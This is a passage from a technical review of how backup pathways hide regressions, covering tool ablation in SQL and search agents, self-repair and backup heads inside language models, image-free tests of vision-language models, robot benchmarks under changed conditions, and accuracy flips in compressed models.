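*What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating masking. Its agent answers questions by writing SQL queries for a database. The database is described to the agent in business terms, and a translator tool turns requests in those terms into SQL. Only the translator's output shows the agent the real table and column names.

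The researchers removed the translator and told the agent to guess the names. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model, the success rate on 135 questions fell only from 80.0% to 76.8%, a difference that chance could explain. The real names closely resemble the business terms, so guessing usually worked.

The researchers then copied the databases and replaced every table and column name in the copies with a meaningless code. This removed the backup, and they could again test the agent with and without the translator.

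| Model | Translator and guessable names | Guessable names only | Translator only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0% | 76.8% | 79.0% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.5% | 51.6% | 47.4% | 14.8% |

Removing the translator lowered Gemini's score by 3.2 points when it could guess the names and by 56.8 when it couldn't. Qwen's score fell by 7.9 and 32.6 points, so guessing hid most of the loss for both models. The agents could still answer some questions when they had no translator and couldn't guess the names, because the database descriptions contained sample queries with the new codes. When the researchers left the old names in the descriptions instead, agents without the translator scored zero.

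How well guessing works depends on the model as well as the names. On a second set of 197 questions, from BigQuery databases whose names the researchers had not changed, removing the translator lowered Gemini's score by 6.6 points and Qwen's by 35.4. A developer who tested only Gemini could conclude that the translator adds little, then switch to a cheaper model and find that the agent does much worse without it.

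With both pathways available, Gemini's success rate was 80.0%, about the same as with the translator alone. If its failures with the translator and its failures when guessing had been independent, the rate should have been about 95%. One likely reason for the gap is that both pathways rely on the model to write a correct query, so they share some failures. The agent may also stick with the translator on questions where guessing would have worked better.

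The experiment removed a tool instead of degrading it, and the agent knew the tool was gone, so it did not have to detect a failure. If a translator began returning wrong column names, an agent might trust them, and guessing would then hide much less of the fault.

In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) damaged a model's knowledge through "unlearning", training meant to make it forget chosen facts, and left tools such as web search as a backup. They tested the model before and after unlearning, with and without the tools. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer.

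| Facts to forget | Model | Unlearning method | Loss without tools | Loss with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous people | Qwen-3-4B | Negative preference optimisation | 13.1 | 6.0 |
| Famous people | Qwen-3-4B | Rejection tuning | 14.8 | 7.1 |
| Famous people | Qwen-3-4B | Gradient ascent | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Famous people | Qwen-3-4B | Direct preference optimisation | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| *Harry Potter* books | Qwen-3-4B | Negative preference optimisation | 28.2 | 13.5 |
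| *Harry Potter* books | Qwen-2.5-7B | Negative preference optimisation | 7.7 | 2.0 |

In four of the six comparisons, the tools hid between half and three-quarters of the lost knowledge. In the other two, the loss was slightly larger with tools than without, so a search tool doesn't always make up for what a model has forgotten. After unlearning, the agents generally used their tools more often when asked about the forgotten facts. A developer could see this compensation in the record of tool calls even when the final answers had hardly changed.

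Here the developer removed the knowledge deliberately and wanted it to stay removed. Testing the model alone would make the unlearning look more effective than it was in the finished agent.

*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with a third pathway. Its questions are about invented authors, and the model answers them alone, with a memory, with a search tool, and with both. These tests don't separate the three pathways, because the memory and the search tool contained no record of the authors the model was supposed to forget and so couldn't supply the missing facts. The researchers tested the original model only without memory or search. Without a score for the undamaged agent, the benchmark can't show how much of the damage the other pathways hide.

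### Parts that lower the score

A tool can also lower an agent's success rate, which makes the effect of removing it harder to interpret. Khoeurn and colleagues replaced the translator with a simple lookup that gave the real name for each business term but wrote no SQL. The agent saw about as many of the names as before, but Gemini's success rate rose from 80.0% to 88.4% on the first set of questions and from 64.8% to 83.1% on BigQuery. The translator couldn't express every query, so the agent spent effort on it and then usually wrote the query itself.

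Removing the translator lowered the BigQuery score only modestly because two larger effects partly offset each other. The agent could no longer see the real names, which lowered the score by 24.9 points, but it also no longer had to deal with the translator, which raised the score by 18.3. No backup had taken over the lost work, but comparing scores with and without the tool can't distinguish this from masking. The lookup test could, because it restored the information without restoring the tool.

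In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) found similar interference between other parts of an agent by testing all 32 combinations of five parts: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five parts, averaged over ten repetitions. On mathematics problems, it solved 43% with tool use, structured reasoning and self-reflection, but only 24% with all five parts.

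The effect was weaker in more capable models. For Llama-3.1-70B, the best combination scored 0.441 on HotpotQA and the full set scored 0.372, but the difference was not statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored almost the same with tool use alone (0.396) as with all five parts (0.398). Most of Liu's parts were extra instructions in the prompt, and stronger models may cope better with long prompts. But the translator lowered the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model than Llama-3.1-8B, so greater ability does not always remove interference.

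Liu's full set of combinations also shows how interference can imitate masking. In one round of tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the agent scored as follows.

| | With tool use | Without tool use | Cost of removing tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 0.284 | 0.047 | 0.237 |
| With memory | 0.180 | 0.075 | 0.105 |

Removing tool use lowered the score less than half as much when the agent had a memory, mainly because adding memory had already lowered the score of the agent with working tools. Over ten repetitions, adding memory made almost no difference to that agent's score (0.233 without memory, 0.227 with it). An agent with only a memory scored just 0.075, so memory was a poor substitute for tool use. An experimenter who suspects masking therefore has to check that the supposed backup performs well alone, as guessing did in the database experiment.

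Tool use looks especially important in Liu's results because it included the command for submitting an answer. Some of the failures without tool use may have been failures to submit.

### When agents compensate

Agents handle temporary faults fairly well, because a retry is often enough. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as booking flights and handling customer complaints while making roughly 15% to 20% of their tool calls fail. Agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs when the only faults were timeouts, 78 when they were incomplete responses, and 75 when they were rate-limit errors. Gupta reports that agents tended to abandon a task after a rate-limit error when they should have waited and tried again, but the four-run difference between timeouts and rate-limit errors could easily be chance.

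The benchmark also compares two ways of building an agent. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, while Reflexion adds a step in which the agent reflects on its failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. Each fault added an average of 1.2 tool calls with ReAct and 1.8 with Reflexion, so even faults that left the success rate unchanged had a measurable effect. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that the benchmark covers only two models and short tasks. Both models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also old by now.

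An agent can work around a permanent fault only by using a different pathway that the fault has left intact. Gemini could replace the translator because the database names were guessable, whereas the agents with faults in every tool could use only their models' knowledge. The agent also has to switch to the intact pathway, which Llama-3.1-8B rarely did in the experiment by Zhang, Wan and colleagues.

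Long tasks pose a further problem, because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older models on chains of dependent steps, without injecting any faults. In one task, the agent had to follow a trail in which each point revealed only the next. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with sixteen. GPT-4o mini's success rate fell from 100% at four steps to 7% at sixteen.

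On long tasks, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, and the agents rarely recovered from it. Retrying can fix a failed tool call, but it doesn't help when an agent has made a mistake without noticing. Shortening the agent's record of earlier steps made success fall faster as tasks grew longer, which suggests that the record helped it stay on course.

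A fault is easier to see on a longer task if the task has no alternative route. Suppose each step succeeds independently and a regression lowers the success rate per step from 99% to 97%. The success rate falls from about 98% to 94% on a two-step task, and from about 85% to 61% on a sixteen-step task. But if the agent can detect a failed step and has one independent retry for each, the sixteen-step success rate falls only from about 99.8% to 98.6%.

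## Experiments that disable parts inside a language model

A language model is one component of an agent, but it has thousands of parts of its own, some of which can substitute for one another. Researchers can switch off any one of these parts and measure how all the others respond, which is much harder to do with a whole agent.

### Layers, heads and ablation

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The text passes through a stack of layers, each with several *attention heads*, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a block of neurons called an *MLP*, which processes the information at each token. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still study because it is simple, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

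Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, which later layers take as input. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for each possible next token. A higher score makes the token more probable.

To ablate a head, researchers overwrite its output and let the rest of the model run as usual. The simplest replacement is zero, but later layers may rely on the head's normal level of output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used the head's average output on similar sentences. Other researchers "resample" by inserting the head's output on a different text.

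### Direct and total effect

A part's *direct effect* is the amount the part itself adds to a token's score. Its *total effect* is how much the score changes when researchers remove the part and let later parts respond. In this invented example, a model completes "The capital of France is", and head A comes before head B and MLP C.

| Contribution to the score for "Paris" | Intact model | Head A removed |
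|---|---|---|
| Head A | +2.0 | 0 |
| Head B | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| MLP C | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Everything else | +8.5 | +8.5 |
| Total score | 10.0 | 9.4 |

Head A has a direct effect of 2.0 but a total effect of 0.6. Later parts make up for the other 1.4 points, or 70% of the loss, by head B adding more than before and MLP C subtracting less. The model still answers "Paris" unless some other token now scores above 9.4, so a test that recorded only answers would probably miss the damage.

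The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect. An early layer may add nothing directly to the score for "Paris" but still be essential because later layers use its output.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 short unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands a drink to somebody. The model has to supply the final name, "Mary". It scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 points. Three "name mover" heads did most of the copying of the name to the output. When the researchers disabled all three at once, the lead shrank by only 5%.

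Eight other heads had taken over from the name movers. Before the name movers were disabled, four of these heads behaved much like them, two copied both names equally, and two tended to copy the wrong name. This is closer to what biologists call degeneracy, in which different parts can do the same job, than to having duplicate parts.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it can't depend too heavily on any of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and disabled the attention heads or the MLP of one layer at a time.

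In one example, disabling the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace lost ones.

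Backups can therefore form without dropout, though dropout may still have encouraged them in GPT-2. This is puzzling because a model never loses a layer in normal use, so the ability to cope with such a loss seems to waste capacity. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break parts of a network by accident, which would favour networks with backups.

### Partial and uneven repair

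In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled single heads rather than whole layers, which are much larger. They tested several model families on ordinary text of the kind found in training data, which is more varied than factual prompts. They define *self-repair* as the direct effect lost minus the actual fall in the score. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score and removing it lowers the score by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

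Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the later parts overcorrected, and the model predicted the token better without the head.

Some of this repair comes from *LayerNorm* rather than from a backup. In this step, the model divides the running total by a measure of the total's size before it computes the scores. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the right token scores 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head enlarges everything else by 2%. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02, or 14.79, so it has fallen by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other part has changed its output.

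Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat the figure as a rough indication because the share was so erratic that they had to limit it to between 0 and 100% for each token. The rescaling makes a head look less important, but it can't change which token scores highest because it enlarges the scores of rival tokens in the same proportion.

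Another part of the repair comes from neurons that, like MLP C in the example, normally subtract from a score and subtract less once the head is gone. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the helpful neurons change with the text, so a developer couldn't simply list the backups and test each one. For a head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest.

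### Backups that look idle

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reused the sentences about Mary and John to test whether the backup heads cause the recovery. When the researchers removed the three name movers, the right name's lead fell from 2.57 to 2.29, and the eight backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers again but held the backups at their normal output, the lead fell a further 0.57 points, so the backups' response caused part of the recovery. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

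The paper also proves that it can be impossible to tell a completely idle backup from a useless part by measuring each part only in the intact model. Gong and colleagues measure every head's effect twice, with the name movers working and with them removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. Testing the database agent with and without guessable names follows the same logic. Their method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

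Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage lowered the figure to 40%, slightly worse than chance. The backups evidently respond to the loss of a particular function rather than to damage in general. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about an image model, where compensation depended on what the missing block had computed, not the size of the disturbance. Rescaling doesn't explain the result either, because the backups kept about 80% of their growth and became easier to identify when the rescaling step was held fixed.

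The method has had less success elsewhere. In twelve tests covering four kinds of head, the correlation between its ranking and the measured repair averaged only 0.12. Some abilities may also have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traced the connections that four models use for the concept of animacy, removed them and searched for a replacement set. It found no strong one, though the search could have missed a backup spread over too many connections.

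A model can also lose its backups during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked two heads that help a very small model, Pythia-14M, interpret ambiguous words. Early in training, disabling both heads did far more damage than disabling either one. By the end, disabling just one of them did nearly as much as disabling both. A part that one version of a model can do without may therefore be necessary in the next version.

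### Backup or counterweight

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the "backup" parts of a model are already active when the model is intact, and that they oppose the main signal. On their account, removing that signal merely releases these parts rather than switching them on.

They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the lead for the right verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers changed their signal in steps. A part that switched on after a failure would hold steady at first and then jump. Instead, the later parts' contributions followed a roughly straight line:

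contribution = *own* + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the main signal, which is 1 in the healthy model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it supports the opposite verdict. *Own* is what the part contributes without the signal, and γ is a fixed number. A part with a negative γ is a *counterweight*. MLP C would fit this description with an *own* value of −0.6 and a γ of −0.4. It subtracts 1.0 at full signal, 0.8 at half and 0.6 at none.

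Of the 81 later parts that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a measurable slope, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. For the median part, a line fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two others to within 9% of the part's range. The study covers only one task, and the researchers selected parts associated with words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. However, seven of the ten heads that they could test on GPT-2's name task also followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. Gong and colleagues found that removing more of the name movers made the backups contribute more, which also fits a gradual response.

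Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling. Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30% is compatible with this because it is a share of the head's direct effect, not of the compensation. The experiments also differ, because reversing a signal doesn't necessarily shrink the running total the way deleting it does.

Parts that counteract each other seem to be common in healthy models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that layers partly cancel the output of the layer just before them in five of seven model families. Models learn this during their initial training. When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer cancelled more of it. When they removed the output, the next layer often added something in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the model. GPT-2 lacks this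 pattern but does have backup heads, so cancellation between neighbouring layers can't fully explain backup behaviour.

A backup that responds in proportion to the damage would offset part of even a small decline, while one that switches on only after a complete failure would leave smaller declines visible. This difference matters for masked regressions because a part that gets somewhat worse is a more realistic regression than one that vanishes.

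Redundancy can also hide damage when no other part responds to it. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that deleting any one part may leave a decision unchanged even though replacing that part's output with its output from another input would reverse the decision. Suppose a model answers "true" if its total is above zero. The total starts at −1, and two parts each add 2, making it 3. Deleting either part leaves 1, so the answer is still "true". Replacing either part's output with the −2 it gives for a false statement brings the total to −1 and reverses the answer. Comparing direct and total effects can distinguish this case from self-repair, because deleting a part here lowers the total by the full 2 points it added.

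### Removing whole layers

Developers sometimes remove entire layers to make a model smaller and cheaper, and the results can suggest a great deal of redundancy. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, cite earlier work by Lad and colleagues in which deleting or swapping middle layers preserved 72% to 95% of predictions. The effect also depends on which layers are removed. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) chose layers by how much accuracy fell without each one, and kept accuracy above 75% on a common-sense test after removing 22% of the layers.

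The apparent damage also depends on how researchers score the answers. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both on the same exam questions in different ways. Only the first few layers seemed important when they compared the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers, but removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops when the models had to write out their answers. On school mathematics problems, the most damaging removals cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy by more than 50 points.

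Retraining a model after removing layers doesn't fully restore its performance. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of a Llama model's layers and then trained it on answers from the intact model. It regained about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63.4% on tasks that required it to write. On mathematics problems, removing layers cut its accuracy from 79.3% to 0.9%, and training on similar problems raised it to only 51.5%.

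The researchers also removed single layers to see which skills suffered. Without certain middle layers, Llama often failed at sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, even when it had to produce only the first token of the answer. Its summaries of news articles mostly held up. Summarising needs little arithmetic, so the summaries would not reveal the loss even if no redundant pathway masked it.

Removing parts both separately and together helps show whether one backs up another. Biologists compare single and multiple gene deletions for the same reason. If removing the parts together does more damage than the separate removals combined, as with GPT-2's name movers and their backups, one part may have been compensating for another. *Accordion* (2026), which tested a model that runs some of its layers twice, found the opposite. Removing the second pass from three neighbouring layers one at a time raised the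 model's prediction error by a total of 24.65 units, but removing all three second passes together raised it by only 8.07. One explanation is that the neighbouring layers depend on each other, so changing one also disrupts the others. The researchers caution that the numbers alone don't identify the mechanism.

Song and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B generally lost less accuracy from layer removal when its questions came with supporting text than when they did not. Search tools supply such text, so a good one may mask some of the damage to an agent's model.

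### Ablations and real regressions

An ablation can put a model into an internal state that no text would produce, and Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of this. The rescaling is a clear example. Gong and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of real compensation, because holding the backups at their normal output made performance worse, and the backups still responded when the rescaling was held constant.

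Even when other parts of a model really do compensate for a disabled part, they may not do so in an ordinary regression. Retraining or compressing a model changes many of its parts at once, possibly including the backups, much as a common-cause failure would. Disabling one head leaves every backup untouched, so these experiments may overstate how much the backups would hide in practice.

Garg and Beck studied damaged input, which does occur in use. Speech transcription and failed tool calls can cause it. They deleted, replaced or misspelled words in questions for five language models, or mixed in irrelevant sentences. The models often still answered correctly, though less often as the damage increased. Small models trained only on clean number sequences also coped with corrupted ones, so a model doesn't need practice with damaged input to recover from it. This robustness could hide a faulty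 tool that garbles part of its output. It isn't evidence about a loss of ability in the model itself, because the researchers damaged only the input.

None of these studies found an internal backup hiding a regression between successive versions of a deployed model. Most measured scores for single tokens rather than success on whole tasks. They do show that masking can happen inside the model itself, so testing the model separately from its tools does not remove every backup. Test results may also depend heavily on the choice of questions. How much the model compensates for the loss of a single head varies greatly from one token to the next, so a damaged model could do well on one set of texts and badly on another that seems just as hard.

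## Tests under changed conditions

Two systems can get the same score on a test and behave very differently once conditions change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) made this point about machine learning in general in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but pass it in different ways. Which of these models a developer gets can depend on something as trivial as the random numbers used to start training.

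Changing the test conditions can reveal regressions that redundant pathways hide, but a low score on the changed test is ambiguous. The system may have lost an ability that an earlier version had, or may never have learned that ability. It may also have the ability but not use it because another pathway is easier, or the new test may simply be harder.

To rule out the last explanation, a developer needs to run the same changed test on an intact version of the system. In the two-pathway example, weakening the backup lowered the healthy agent's score by 3.5 points and the damaged agent's by 35, so most of the damaged agent's drop came from the fault. If both scores had dropped by 35 points, the drop would not have been evidence of a fault. Many researchers who changed test conditions were criticising a benchmark rather than looking for a regression, so they often had no intact version to compare.

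### Removing the images

Vision-language models answer questions about images. The simplest way to test whether a question can be answered without its image is to delete the image and ask again.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six benchmarks with the images removed. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. On individual benchmarks they kept 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top of that range. Some of the remaining accuracy was luck, since a model that picks at random from four options is right a quarter of the time. The models scored higher with the images, so they could use them to some extent, but they didn't need them for many questions.

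If a model scores 80% with images and keeps three-quarters of that score without them, losing the ability to process images entirely would lower its score only to 60%. A modest decline in that ability might go unnoticed.

When Asadi and colleagues asked about images they had not attached, the models also confidently described non-existent details more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that testers commonly add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. A search agent usually has to detect a failure before it switches to a backup, but these models answer from the text whether or not they detect one, so a user may see nothing unusual when an image fails to upload.

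Some of the right answers that models give without images come from general knowledge. *MMGist* (2026) gave five models only the text of each question, and they averaged 51.2% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions, and 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about science diagrams. Others come from patterns in the test itself. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) trained a model on the text of some test questions and then tested it on the rest, always without images. Training raised its score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, whose questions follow templates, but helped little on MMMU. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It then outscored every frontier model they tested, and the average radiologist, without access to the X-rays.

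A model's knowledge can still help a user whose image fails to load, but a pattern in the test questions helps the model only on the test. If such a pattern hid a fault from the developer, the fault would affect users from the start.

How strong a backup appears also depends on the prompt. The creators of VideoMME, a video benchmark, reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below 15% without the video. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports 41.4% for the same model, probably because a slightly different prompt stopped it from refusing to answer. So if a score collapses when an experimenter removes an input, the model may still have a backup but be refusing to answer.

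Another approach is to rewrite the questions so that they need the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), this lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on one set from 69.3% to 42.0%. The paper acknowledges that the new questions might be harder for reasons unrelated to vision. The researchers therefore tested open models on the new questions without the image, and accuracy fell to almost nothing. This shows that the new questions need the image, but it doesn't show how much of the 27-point drop came from losing a shortcut.

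*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compares LLaVA, an old vision-language model, with Vicuna, the language model that LLaVA's developers added vision to. LLaVA consistently scored lower than Vicuna on identical text-only questions. This is a real regression, and a developer who tested LLaVA only on questions with images could miss it. The paper attributes the decline to how the model behaves when it receives no image, so the knowledge may still be there.

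### Robots that replay their training

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows written instructions to move objects. Many *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements, score above 90% on it. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, with the objects shifted by amounts too small to see.

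A modified version of the benchmark changes the objects, positions, instructions, tasks or surroundings. Models that had scored above 90% often fell to zero when the objects were moved or the task was changed. In one test, the bottle the robot was supposed to pick up was missing, but the robot still reached for the usual spot and closed its gripper on air. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters.

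These models were replaying practised movements. Nothing suggests they could ever find an object that had moved, so they never learned this ability rather than losing it.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* that the changed tasks are possible. They trained a general reasoning model on LIBERO by trial and error and compared it with published results for π0.5, a vision-language-action model that had learned from demonstrations.

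| Model | Usual test | Objects swapped | New task in a familiar scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 20.8% | 0.75% |
| Reasoning model | 74.4% | 57.5% | 57.4% |

The reasoning model lost only 17 points under either change, so greater difficulty alone can't explain π0.5's collapse. But the reasoning model is a different system rather than an intact version of π0.5, so the comparison can't show that π0.5 lost an ability.

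The 0.75% figure may also be too low. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) explain in *RageVLA* that the usual test software takes the instruction from the task file's name, which stays the same when the task changes. Some models may therefore have received the old instruction while the grader checked for the new goal. Singh and Kanjilal cite an independent test in which π0.5 scored 4% with the old instructions and 26% with the new ones. This problem doesn't affect the test with swapped objects, because its instruction doesn't change.

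Changing a test can make some episodes impossible to complete. Singh and Kanjilal's own model succeeded in 44.5% of episodes when the target object was 35 cm from its usual place, but in half of those episodes the object was out of the arm's reach. In the episodes where the object was within reach, their model succeeded 83% of the time, while π0.5 never succeeded.

### Robots with a spare source of information

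Some robot experiments come much closer to testing for masking because they compare models with and without a particular input. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one model normally and another without instructions, then tested both on LIBERO's four sets of tasks.

| Set of tasks | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
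| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three sets, each scene has only one task, so a robot can tell what to do by looking. In the Goal set, several tasks share a scene. The normal model scored 97.4% there, so the Goal tasks are not especially hard for a model that can use instructions. A developer who tested only on the Object set could release a robot that ignores instructions.

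A second camera can act as a backup too. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change, such as different lighting or a different starting position for the robot's arm. Moving the main camera lowered the range of scores from 76.5–97.6% to 0.3–66.4%. Two of the ten models were versions of OpenVLA-OFT, one with an extra camera on the robot's wrist and one without.

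| Version | Usual test | Main camera moved | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main and wrist cameras | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% |
| Main camera only | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% |

The wrist camera appears to add less than two points on the usual test, but it adds 43 when the main camera moves. Fei and colleagues also blacked out the main camera in three models that had both cameras, and the models still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of tasks. With both cameras black, success fell almost to zero. The two versions of OpenVLA-OFT were trained separately, though, so the table does not show what would happen if a robot's wrist camera broke after training.

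Singh and Kanjilal tested that kind of failure by changing a finished model's inputs. Their robot gets a list of objects with their positions, a close-up summary from the wrist camera, and a general summary of the scene. Each figure below comes from 200 episodes.

| Input to the robot | Objects in usual places | Objects swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Object list missing | 96.5% | 69% |
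| Wrist summary missing | 94% | 78% |
| Wrong positions in the object list | 21.5% | 3% |

The intact robot did equally well in both layouts, so the swap did not make the tasks harder for it. Without the object list, it did as well as before in the usual layout but lost about 27 points in the swapped one. This is a properly controlled example of masking, although the researchers removed the input deliberately. They had also partly built in the backup by leaving out inputs at random during training so that the robot would not depend on any single one.

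The last row shows a limit to this protection. The robot could work without the list, but it still relied on the list when it was wrong, even though the camera images were correct. So the usual test would clearly reveal a fault that garbles the object positions but miss one that deletes the list.

Newer models perform better under changed conditions. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports 45.0% on LIBERO-PRO's tests of swapped objects and new tasks, compared with 11.0% for π0.5. Under the changes Fei and colleagues devised, the model in *RoboSeed* (2026) fell from 96.75% on the usual test to 80.03%, and the one in *ΔWAM* (2026) fell from 98.2% to 87.8%.

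### Familiar facts and new ones

*LiveBrowseComp* tests search agents with and without tools on both the old BrowseComp questions and new ones about recent facts. The comparison shows how much the models' own knowledge had been hiding weaknesses in their search ability.

With tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 73.0% of the old questions correctly at least once in four attempts. Removing the tools lowered its score by 28.5 points, a loss of 39% of its successes. On the new questions, it averaged 28.0% with tools, and removing them lowered its score by at least 26 points, a loss of more than 90% of its successes. The two losses look similar in points because the agent did much worse on the new questions even with tools. When the score with tools also drops, it helps to compare the share of successes lost as well as the points.

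Scores on the old questions could also mislead a developer choosing between models. GLM 5.1 scored 68.0% on the old questions, compared with 51.4% for DeepSeek v3.2, but on the new questions it scored 33.9%, compared with 37.6% for DeepSeek v3.2. Replacing DeepSeek v3.2 with GLM 5.1 could therefore raise an agent's score on the old questions while making it worse at finding recent facts.

If new questions are not available, a developer can use a model that answers fewer of the existing ones from memory. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) compares search agents by having the same model write the final answer from what each one finds. Without any search results, DeepSeek answered 36.65% of the 3,869 questions correctly and Qwen3-32B answered 18.58%. The researchers chose Qwen so that answers from memory would hide less of the difference between search agents, though they could still hide some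 of it.

Altering the facts also works, as in Khoeurn and colleagues' experiment with coded database names. Their intact version was a Gemini agent with a working translator, and its score stayed steady, which shows that the altered databases were not much harder in themselves. An equivalent experiment for a stale search tool would test both a healthy tool and a stale one on old and new facts.

### Compressed models

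Compression is the closest of these cases to a true hidden regression, because the developer has versions of the same model from before and after the change. Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, for example by *pruning* them (removing some of their internal connections) or *quantising* them (storing their numbers less precisely). They often report afterwards that average accuracy has barely changed.

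Average accuracy can hide regressions. According to *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), Hooker and colleagues showed in 2019 that pruned image classifiers kept their overall accuracy while losing accuracy mainly on a few classes and unusual examples. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found something similar in language models. After compression, some right answers became wrong and a similar number of wrong answers became right, which they call "flips". The compressed models were also significantly worse than the originals at writing free-form answers, even when their benchmark accuracy was similar. The difficulty of the writing test can't explain this gap, because the original models were given the same test.

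Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between models before and after compression in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*. The share of questions on which a model's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right was typically about five times the change in its accuracy. Accuracy did not change in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the compressed model got a different set of questions right.

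Singh compressed Qwen2.5-7B by two methods and gave both versions the same 1,000 mathematics problems. They scored 74.28% and 73.70%, but 9.12% of answers were right only in the first version and 8.54% only in the second. Gains on some questions offset losses on others, so a success rate can miss a fault even when no backup pathway hides it.

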